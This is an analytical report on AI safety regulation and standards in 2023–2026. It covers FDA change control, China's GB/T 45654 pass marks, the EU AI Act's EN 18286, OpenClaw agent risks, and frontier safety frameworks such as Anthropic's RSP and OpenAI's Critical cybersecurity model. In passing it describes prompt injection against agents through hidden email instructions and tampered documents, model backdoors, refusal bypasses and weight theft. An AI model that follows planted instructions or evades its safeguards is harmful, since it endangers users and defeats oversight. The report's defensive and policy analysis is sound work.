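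The FDA might also reject such a plan. Its guidance calls for specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and a switch to whatever model the developer releases next is not very specific. Updating the drug list or retraining the model on a hospital's own records would fit the guidance better. A completely new model probably needs a new review, because it may behave differently on inputs that the vendor never thought to test.

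### TC260's guide for other applications

Most AI applications have no equivalent of the FDA. In January 2026 TC260 published a draft guide to AI application security that covers every industry, and more detailed guides for individual sectors are planned. The draft guide is a recommendation. Its drafters included banks, technology companies and government data centres for health, education and emergencies.

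Under the draft, an organisation grades an application on a five-step scale from low to especially serious risk. It also grades the maturity of every company that builds or runs the application, and any company whose grade is lower than the application's must improve or be replaced. This is sensible, but the draft doesn't give the title or number of the national standards that would define the two scales.

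The required tests depend on what the application does. If it controls a machine, testers check for unplanned collisions and violent shaking. If it makes important decisions, they check whether it can explain them, whether it handles disturbed inputs and whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If the application narrowly fails a test, developers may adjust the model and try again, but after a clear failure they have to redesign the application. They repeat the tests every year and whenever the risks change. After a serious incident or a major change in how people use it, the existing safety design has to pass again or the project returns to the planning stage.

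The draft also includes parts of an emergency plan. Planners have to provide for one-button human takeover, a return to an earlier version and an emergency shutdown. In a serious incident, operators should be able to shut down the service or switch to a backup. Where machines work among people, a manual off switch must be within easy reach. The draft encourages companies to help seriously injured people immediately and unconditionally, because establishing fault can take a long time.

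The retirement provisions would help the dosing assistant's vendor. An operator has to let users move to another service before closing the old one, because a sudden stop could itself cause harm.

### OpenClaw and standards for agents

An AI agent plans and carries out actions with tools, for example by reading email, changing files or buying things. OpenClaw, a free AI agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Its broad access makes it both useful and dangerous. An agent that reads email might follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a message.

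China's industry ministry warned in February 2026 that badly configured copies of OpenClaw were exposing users to attacks and data leaks. In March the national computer emergency team warned of hidden instructions, accidental deletion of data, malicious add-ons and flaws in the program itself. Bloomberg reported the same month that the authorities had told state agencies and state-owned companies, including big banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies to people who built products with it.

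Keeping an agent off office computers is a crude measure, but it limits the damage even if nobody understands why the agent makes mistakes. It does little to protect people who run agents at home. TC260's draft guide divides responsibility among data providers, builders, operators and users, but someone who installs OpenClaw at home acts as builder, operator and user without a safety department's help.

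Standards for AI agents were at an early stage in 2026. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January. NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, which began with consultations on agents' security and on how to identify agents and limit their authority. The consultations may lead to good standards, but they did not themselves give companies a standard to follow.

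### What only the model's maker knows

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), from an industry association, describe the safety duties of companies that build on someone else's model. The guidelines distinguish these application providers, which build the product people use, from model providers and from orchestrated service providers, which connect models to tools and data. The guidelines cover 18 areas, from audits to the security of users' devices. Under the guidelines, an application provider's audits should concentrate on how it connects the model, checks inputs and outputs, and protects users.

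In practice, the split is less clear. Of the first five controls, all on auditing, only two contain anything specific to application providers. The common text requires every provider to keep evidence that includes training datasets and to trace the links between training data, model versions and products. The dosing assistant's vendor can do this for data it added itself, but not for the data behind the general-purpose model. The Cloud Security Alliance does, however, limit each provider's audit to its own area of responsibility.

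The table lists duties that a vendor or hospital can't fully meet by itself.

| Duty | What the model's maker must supply | What the vendor or hospital can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retest after every model change | Advance notice and a fixed version number | Rerun the same tests every day and notice some changes late |
| Show that the test cases are new to the model | A way to check them against the training data | Write new cases and keep them secret |
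| Look for backdoors | Access to the model's internals, or an independent examination | Try suspicious inputs, with little chance of finding the right one |
| Find the cause of a wrong dose | The maker's logs and help with the investigation | Keep records of its own inputs and outputs |
| Learn about rare failures | Reports from the maker's other customers | Pool reports from its own hospitals |
| Return to an earlier version | Continued access to that version | Switch the assistant off |

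A maker may have good reasons to withhold some of this, since training data can be private or commercially valuable and details of a weakness can help attackers. The maker could still let an independent examiner review them and give customers the results. Notices of changes and expiry dates for old versions reveal very little, so a maker has hardly any excuse for withholding them.

Operators of critical infrastructure have the same problem. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that existing frameworks give these operators little guidance on models that a supplier controls. In their example, an electricity company uses a supplier's AI assistant, and an attacker tampers with a document or update that the assistant relies on. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation, and a tired operator accepts it. It is then unclear whether the supplier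 or the electricity company has to find the cause.

Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI system can access and do, requiring human approval for important steps, and keeping a way to undo them. A deployer can do most of this without knowing anything about the training data. For example, the hospital could let the dosing assistant read patients' records but not change them, and have a doctor place each order.

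## Data and product safety: measured requirements in China and Europe, 2023 to 2026

A vendor that can't look inside a model can still test it by asking a thousand questions and counting the bad answers. China's national standard for generative AI uses such counts and sets fixed pass marks for training data and for a model's answers. The EU's first standard for the AI Act sets out how companies should manage their work but lets them choose most of the numbers themselves.

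### How China arrived at fixed marks

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures require companies that offer generative AI to the public to train it on lawful data, respect personal information and keep certain content out of its answers. They set no numerical limits, so a company could not tell how much bad data was allowed.

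In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document with sample sizes and pass marks. In April 2025, the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, based on that document. It took effect on 1 November. The 2024 document required a company building on another firm's model to choose one already on file with the authorities. The national standard drops this requirement and only recommends that the company tell the public which model it uses.

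The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
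| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, useless content | 20 |

The last group concerns services such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. The standard covers services for the public, so it would probably not apply to the dosing assistant as long as only hospital doctors used it. If the vendor released a version for patients, a grossly wrong dose would count as a failure.

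### Checks on the training data

Before a company collects data from a website, a supplier or a public dataset, it must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning any of the first 29 risks, the company may not use the source. It repeats the check after collecting the data, then filters everything that remains using keyword lists, human spot checks and classifiers (models that sort content into categories).

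An assessor can test the result in two ways. People read at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and must find at least 96% of them clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data and must find at least 98% of it clean. The company has already filtered the data with the same kinds of software, so the software will probably miss whatever it missed the first time. The human check is therefore better evidence, even though its pass mark is lower. In a training set of a billion documents, a 4% allowance would permit 40 million bad ones.

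The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it every week. Keyword matching is imprecise, because a word that usually signals pornography may also appear in a gynaecology textbook that a medical model ought to learn from.

The company must also be able to show where its data came from. It needs a licence for open datasets, a contract for purchased data and a record of what it collected itself. It may not collect data from pages whose owners have blocked automatic collection, or buy data from a seller who can't document its source and quality. It needs several sources for each language and each type of data, and it must combine foreign data with Chinese data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard doesn't define.

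The standard allows no violations involving personal information. An assessor samples at least 4,000 items, and for every item that contains personal information, the company must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in a thousand contained personal information without either, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one such item (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰). Few companies that train on ordinary web pages could pass on consent alone, although Chinese privacy law allows reasonable use of information that is already public. The standard's Georgetown University translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

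Two companion standards from April 2025 cover training data (GB/T 45652) and annotation (GB/T 45674), which means labeling examples so that a model can learn from them. The Standardization Administration of China's 2024 draft on training data would require a record of each item's origin, such as a web address or dataset name. For an item generated by a model, the record would have to give the model's version and the date. If the dosing model learned a wrong children's dose from one website, the developer could use these records to find everything from that site, remove it and retrain the model.

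The draft also requires an emergency plan for the data layer, covering incidents such as leaks. Assessors check that the company has a response team and a written plan, and they read the records of how it handled earlier incidents. The records are the most informative of the three, because a company can write a plan that it can't carry out.

GB/T 45654 requires annotators to pass a test before they start and bars them from reviewing their own work. The company must sample each batch of ordinary annotations, redo any batch that contains errors and discard any that contains illegal content. A second person must approve every annotation meant to make the model safer. This extra check is sensible because a wrong label there trains the model to treat a dangerous answer as a good one.

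A separate, mandatory standard has applied since September 2025 to the labels that show the public that AI generated a picture or a text.

### Pass marks for the answers

To test a model's answers, the company or an outside assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks and every language and medium the service supports. The bank must be updated at least once a month. People check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software checks the answers to another sample of the same size. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

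A model could do well on such a test by refusing to answer anything difficult, so the standard also measures refusals, using two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more that it ought to answer. With samples of 300, this allows up to 15 mistakes of each kind.

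The second bank covers gender, age, occupation and health, along with Chinese politics, history, culture and "heroic martyrs". For a medical model that does not deal with history, the bank may omit the history questions, but they then move to the bank of questions the model should refuse. Read literally, the main text of the standard is stricter than these marks, because it requires a model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. The 5% allowance appears only in an appendix of reference methods.

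Few of the requirements for the product around the model are numerical. If a company trains on users' conversations, users must be able to turn this off in about four clicks. The company must publish the service's limitations, keep backups, employ enough people to monitor the service, and accept complaints and set its own deadlines for handling them. It must protect minors who use the service or keep them out. If the model runs on a user's own device, the company must send security updates whenever the device is online.

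The standard also requires "emergency management measures" for the model but does not specify any. An assessor checks only that the company has documented such measures and kept records of how it dealt with problems.

### What a pass mark proves

With a 90% pass mark, up to 100 of 1,000 answers may fail. Every failure counts equally, whether the answer reveals a trade secret or could poison a patient.

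The score is also only an estimate. For 1,000 answers and a true rate of 90%, the sampling error is about ±2 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019). A model whose true rate is 89% should fail, but it has about a one-in-six chance of passing the human test. The standard does not limit attempts, and over four attempts with new questions, that model has roughly an even chance of passing at least once.

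Human judgement also introduces error. Two careful people may disagree on whether an answer "harms the national image". If the judges wrongly accept three answers in every hundred, this error is larger than the sampling error, and asking more questions does not reduce it.

Even if a test finds no bad answers in 1,000, the true rate could still be about 0.3% by the rule of three, or 30,000 bad answers in 10 million.

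Ordinary use should produce fewer failures than these rates suggest, because the test questions are meant to cover risky subjects, whereas most people ask about recipes or homework. The 90% mark also applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering in the finished product. But the average over a fixed set of questions is a poor measure of the risk from attackers, who can try thousands of wordings and keep the one that works.

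The most serious weakness, I would argue on the arithmetic alone, is that no single risk has a mark of its own.

If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 20 on endangering people's health, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model that answered all ten dangerously would lose only one percentage point.

### Political content and other harms

The standard's critics see it mainly as a tool of censorship. In their preface to the draft on training data, the Georgetown translators point out that safety in the draft includes suppressing criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

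A count of the questions only partly supports this. Of the eight risks in the first group, three are plainly political: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security, interests or image. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, which many countries restrict. The standard requires at least 150 questions on the three political risks, out of 1,130 that it assigns to particular risks. But whoever builds the question bank can choose the subjects of the other 870, and a company that needs the Cyberspace Administration's approval has good reason to use them for political questions.

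The limit on refusals also has a political effect. The bank of questions that a model must answer includes some about China's political system, and the answers must not violate core socialist values. Developers therefore have to train the model to give acceptable answers to these questions instead of training it to refuse them.

The standard is useful against some other harms. It includes tests for nine kinds of discrimination, and developers must look for backdoors, audit the software they build with and keep training systems separate from those that serve users. It has no specific tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or for agents that exceed their instructions. In its 2024 document, TC260 at least told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make such weapons, but the national standard dropped that passage. A question about building a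 bomb might still fall under terrorism, but someone without specialist knowledge couldn't judge whether the answer would work.

### How the AI Act relies on standards

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems but gives no figures. Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They don't specify, for example, how accurate a dosing assistant has to be.

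Since the 1980s, EU legislators have set the goals of product law and left the details to technical committees, which can revise them without a new law. For AI, the European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee drafts the standards. National members comment on each draft during the enquiry stage. According to the Commission's request, the presumption of conformity extends only to what a listed standard covers.

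A standard gains this effect only after the European Commission has reviewed the finished text, assessed it positively and listed it, as the Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The inquiry also covered how open the drafting was and who could take part, and it led the Ombudsman to call for more transparency in November 2026. These questions matter more for AI than for lifts because a committee that decides how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system is making a political choice, even if it looks technical.

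### The quality-management standard

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October. A vendor that follows it is presumed to have adequate quality management, but must still show by other means that its product is accurate and secure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

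CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), an enquiry draft numbered prEN 18286, borrows several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001 but defines quality as compliance with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 largely lets a company choose its own objectives, but under the draft, those objectives must serve the Act's. The published standard may differ in places.

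**Life cycle.** The company has to manage the system from the first idea to retirement. It must state the intended purpose and turn the legal requirements into checkable specifications. Its test plans must contain numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for accepting the results. The dosing assistant's vendor would have to write down a maximum rate of excessive doses, but would choose the rate itself.

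**Data management.** The draft lists the operations that need a procedure, including collection, labelling, storage, filtering and deletion, but it has no equivalent of the Chinese 5% limit. A vendor could follow every procedure and still train only on adults' records, unless its own data requirements mentioned children.

**Supply chain.** Companies have to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor those suppliers, and keep purchased components under their own quality system. They are also advised to require suppliers to deliver components with no known vulnerabilities and to disclose any found later. A standard for the vendor can't bind the model's developer, but the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to companies that build on them. If the developer provides too little, the vendor has to do more testing or find another supplier.

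The company must review both intended and unintended changes. If a change was not part of the original assessment and affects compliance or the intended purpose, it is a "substantial modification", and the AI Act requires a new assessment. As with the FDA's change plans, the company can describe some changes in advance, along with the tests and limits each must meet. It should also consider the combined effect of changes, since updates that are harmless individually can together produce a different product.

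**Post-market monitoring.** Monitoring starts when the system goes on the market and continues until nobody uses it. The company has to define what counts as a breach of its objectives, which could be a single event, a number of events in a given period or a gradual drift. This definition is similar to a critical limit in a meat plant. If the system normally makes two excessive suggestions a day across 100 hospitals, the vendor might set its alarm to go off at more than five. Chance alone would set it off about once every two months, and a tenfold increase in excessive suggestions would almost certainly set it off on the first day.

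The draft also requires the vendor to trace each version of a system to every business it supplied with that version. In an emergency, the vendor could use that record to find out which hospitals to call. If the vendor can't monitor the system itself, it must describe any monitoring the hospital needs to do in the instructions for use.

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company must investigate whether its system caused the incident, and must report it to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It also needs a procedure for customers to report incidents and suspend use. If the investigation finds the quality system inadequate, the company must review that system.

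A thousandfold overdose that the pharmacist intercepts is not a serious incident under this definition, because nobody was harmed. The vendor might record it as a breach of its own objectives, but authorities might never hear of it. To learn from near misses, a regulator would need a separate reporting system, like the one NASA runs for pilots.

### The standards still missing

The standards that would cover the product itself in more detail were not ready in 2026. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 lists the main ones.

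| Draft | Subject | Articles of the AI Act | What it could settle for the dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | How to judge whether the remaining risk of an overdose is acceptable |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | 10 | Whether the data represent children and other groups well enough |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | What a doctor must see before accepting a dose |
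| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | How to test the error rate |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | How to protect the assistant from hidden instructions |

Pouget and Zuhdi found in 2024 that there was no way to grade violations of rights, and the risk standard went furthest towards solving this problem. The draft of EN 18286 takes a definition from it that bases severity on how strong the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be undone and whether children are among those affected. The definition does not require a numerical scale, so two companies could grade the same harm differently, but both would have to consider these factors.

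CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, went out to members in May 2026. In October, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updates, still listed every standard except EN 18286 as under development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

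### Why the standards were late, and what the EU did about it

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The timetable was unrealistic from the start, because European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, and the Commission had allowed less than two. The request also came 14 months before the final AI Act appeared, so the drafters began work on requirements that legislators could still change.

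In June 2026 the legislators agreed to amend the Act. The Parliament adopted its position on the 16th, and the Council followed on the 29th (Council of the European Union, 2026). According to the amending regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the burden on companies was heavier than expected because standards were late and national authorities and assessment arrangements were slow to be set up.

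The amendment delayed the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, by 12 months to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if some standards are still missing.

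Supporters of the delay can argue that companies would otherwise have paid to comply with one interpretation of the law in 2026 and another when the standards arrived. Small vendors would have suffered most, because they can't afford to develop and defend their own methods. Opponents have a good reply in the draft of EN 18286, which notes that the essential requirements are written so that assessors can apply them without harmonised standards, and which lets companies use other standards or their own solutions if they justify them. The delay also sets an awkward precedent, because companies sit on the drafting committees and gain time when the committees are slow. This gives them an incentive to stall, though there is no evidence here that any did.

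The new dates look achievable for some of the standards. EN 18286 took a year from enquiry to listing. At the same pace, the risk standard would be ready around May 2027, seven months before the first duties begin. That would leave companies little time to rebuild a product that turned out not to comply.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a general reform of standard-setting to cut the average time from six years to four. The reform would set clearer deadlines, guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law, and make it easier to use common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself when standards are late. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the reform may come too late for the first AI standards.

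### Fixed marks and process duties compared

A Chinese regulator can check a company's score by drawing 1,000 new questions and repeating the test. Checking a vendor's quality system in Europe takes longer, because an auditor has to read the vendor's procedures, interview its staff and decide whether its limits are sensible. Two competent auditors may come to different conclusions.

Fixed pass marks are also easier to game. A company can write its own questions and train the model on similar ones. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, which is good practice if the company tests with different questions. Otherwise, the score mostly measures how well the model has learned the test. Monthly updates to the questions help only if the new ones are different in kind. A regulator could prevent much of this by keeping its own questions secret, limiting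 the number of attempts and setting a separate pass mark for each risk.

Vendors can game process duties too, by documenting work that nobody does. The advantage of these duties is that they adapt to the product. A 90% mark may be tolerable for a chatbot's raw output but is far too low for drug doses. The European approach requires the vendor to choose a limit that suits the intended purpose and change it when monitoring shows it was wrong.

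The two standards overlap more than this comparison suggests. The Chinese standard has many process duties, such as training annotators, and the European draft requires numerical limits. They differ mainly in who chooses the numbers. It is too early to compare their results, because at the end of 2026 the Chinese standard had been in force for only about a year and the European duties had not begun.

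Suppose the dosing model confuses micrograms with milligrams once in 5,000 suggestions. The Chinese test of a version for patients might include ten questions on accuracy, which would give it about a one-in-500 chance of catching the fault. A European vendor with a limit of one error in 10,000 would run 30,000 cases, find about six such errors and hold the product back. If it had chosen a limit of one in 1,000, it could release the product with the same test results.

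## Technical safety: thresholds and security for frontier models, 2023 to 2026

The dosing assistant's vendor can set a limit on wrong doses because it can count them. The company that trained the underlying model also has to consider harms that should never happen even once, such as a terrorist using the model to make a biological weapon. A maximum rate makes no sense for these harms, so the leading developers have set capability thresholds and promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches one.

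These limits apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers publish the limits in frontier safety frameworks. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, so a model could meet every limit and still make ordinary errors, such as confusing micrograms with milligrams.

### The four steps of a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for a hypothetical developer. The steps for cyberattacks are as follows.

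1. The developer names a dangerous capability, in this case carrying out damaging cyberattacks without human help, for no more than human experts would cost.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level at which further safeguards become due. In the template, a model reaches the threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.
3. It tests the model at set points during development and before release. The testers have to get the best performance they can out of the model, because a criminal would do the same.
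4. It applies the safeguards for that level. Before training such a model, it must secure its computers well enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Before release, it must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, watch for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

The security has to be in place first because anyone who copies the weights has the model without its safeguards.

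A test score is only an estimate of a model's ability. Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 challenges and adds safeguards if it solves at least ten. A model with a true success rate of 50%, exactly at the threshold, would solve nine or fewer about 41% of the time, and the developer would not add safeguards. Lowering the cutoff to six solved challenges reduces the chance of missing that model to about 2%, but some weaker models would then get safeguards they don't need.

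Testing is harder for biological weapons because volunteers cannot be allowed to build one. A model crosses METR's threshold if its guidance makes amateurs significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each treated a model as possibly that dangerous, as a precaution. The template therefore counts any model that scores similarly to those models on related tests as over the threshold until better evidence shows otherwise. This rule is sensible, but it measures a model's similarity to other models rather than how dangerous it is.

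### From Anthropic's policy to Seoul and Shanghai

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research centre GovAI. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. The policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

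In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests were required to give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up short of the danger level, but those in one domain were not designed to do so. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but nobody else was in a position to find them.

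Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

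The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise. In March 2026 Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks, so by their count at least four of the 16 had not published one more than a year after the deadline.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published a framework meant as an example for other developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's two kinds of limit. If a model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight before continuing work. A model that crosses a red line poses an unacceptable risk, and the developer may have to restrict its further development or release. The yellow line gives the developer time to prepare, much as an "alert" at a nuclear plant comes before a general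 emergency.

The Shanghai framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Developers are also expected to predict a model's abilities before training it. One of the framework's red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which is broad enough that a good textbook arguably crosses it. The framework lists tests for this red line, including a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, so how strict the line is in practice depends largely on the score a developer chooses as its limit.

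The Shanghai framework is also voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test models for safety before release, and five more joined an updated version in 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but it has not published the results.

### How legislators used the frameworks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer that signs the code must write a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of its models has reached. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have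 reached so far, and send the European AI Office the full framework within five working days of completing it. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. If the risk becomes unacceptable, it must restrict the model, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model from the market.

The code also requires developers to apply the tiers with a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that emerge after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around. Acting at six solved challenges instead of ten follows the same idea, although the developer still decides the size of the margin. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

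California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they apply above each threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar requirement. Both laws, like the EU code, also set deadlines for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

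When a law makes a company follow its own framework, the company's lawyers will prefer vague promises, because a prosecutor can more easily prove that it broke a precise one. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, alongside the more ambitious RSP. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the compliance document for containing no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. The EU code leaves less room for vague promises because it prescribes some of a framework's contents.

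### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. That month, just as the ASL-3 security standard came into use, Anthropic loosened it to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, but called the change a minor revision.

The next threshold was AI that could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but conceded that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had done so, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the junior-researcher threshold. The remaining threshold for AI research was a model that could compress two years of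 progress into one. The new policy also no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5, and describes SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

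Anthropic also argued that a developer that pauses alone falls behind less careful competitors and can then do less safety research. Williams and Freund report another argument, that if reaching a threshold is burdensome, a company is tempted not to admit it has done so. Any rule whose trigger the company controls has this weakness. The aircraft industry had the same problem when Boeing assessed its own software on the 737 MAX.

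| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No such promise |
| Safeguards already in place (ASL-3) | Required | Still required |
| Protection of weights against states | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
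| Competitors | Safeguards could be lowered if others did not match them | Anthropic will try to match better safeguards if the cost is similar |

The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second widened the exception to any case in which another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund find that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, one reader thought it would be strange to read an earlier essay's promise of delays "if needed" as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

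Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw an early draft and liked the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but he worried about "frog-boiling", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*. Without a fixed limit, a company can justify a series of small steps until it has accepted a danger it would once have refused. Painter also took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the models.

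Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy negatively but came to view it more positively. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would break. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because reporting that the risk is too high would draw less attention than pausing. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

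In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). So the company can slow down without a pledge, but nobody outside it could have known beforehand what would trigger the delay or how long it would last, both of which a threshold is supposed to settle.

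### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. For Critical models, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for a model called GPT-6 Astra and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named the model OpenAI's first Critical model for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

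OpenAI therefore treated the threshold as a reason to restrict access to the model, not to withhold it. A good argument for this is that defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before criminals find them. But the restrictions work only while users can't find prompts that bypass them and the model stays on computers that OpenAI controls, since a thief who copied the weights could run Astra without the refusals.

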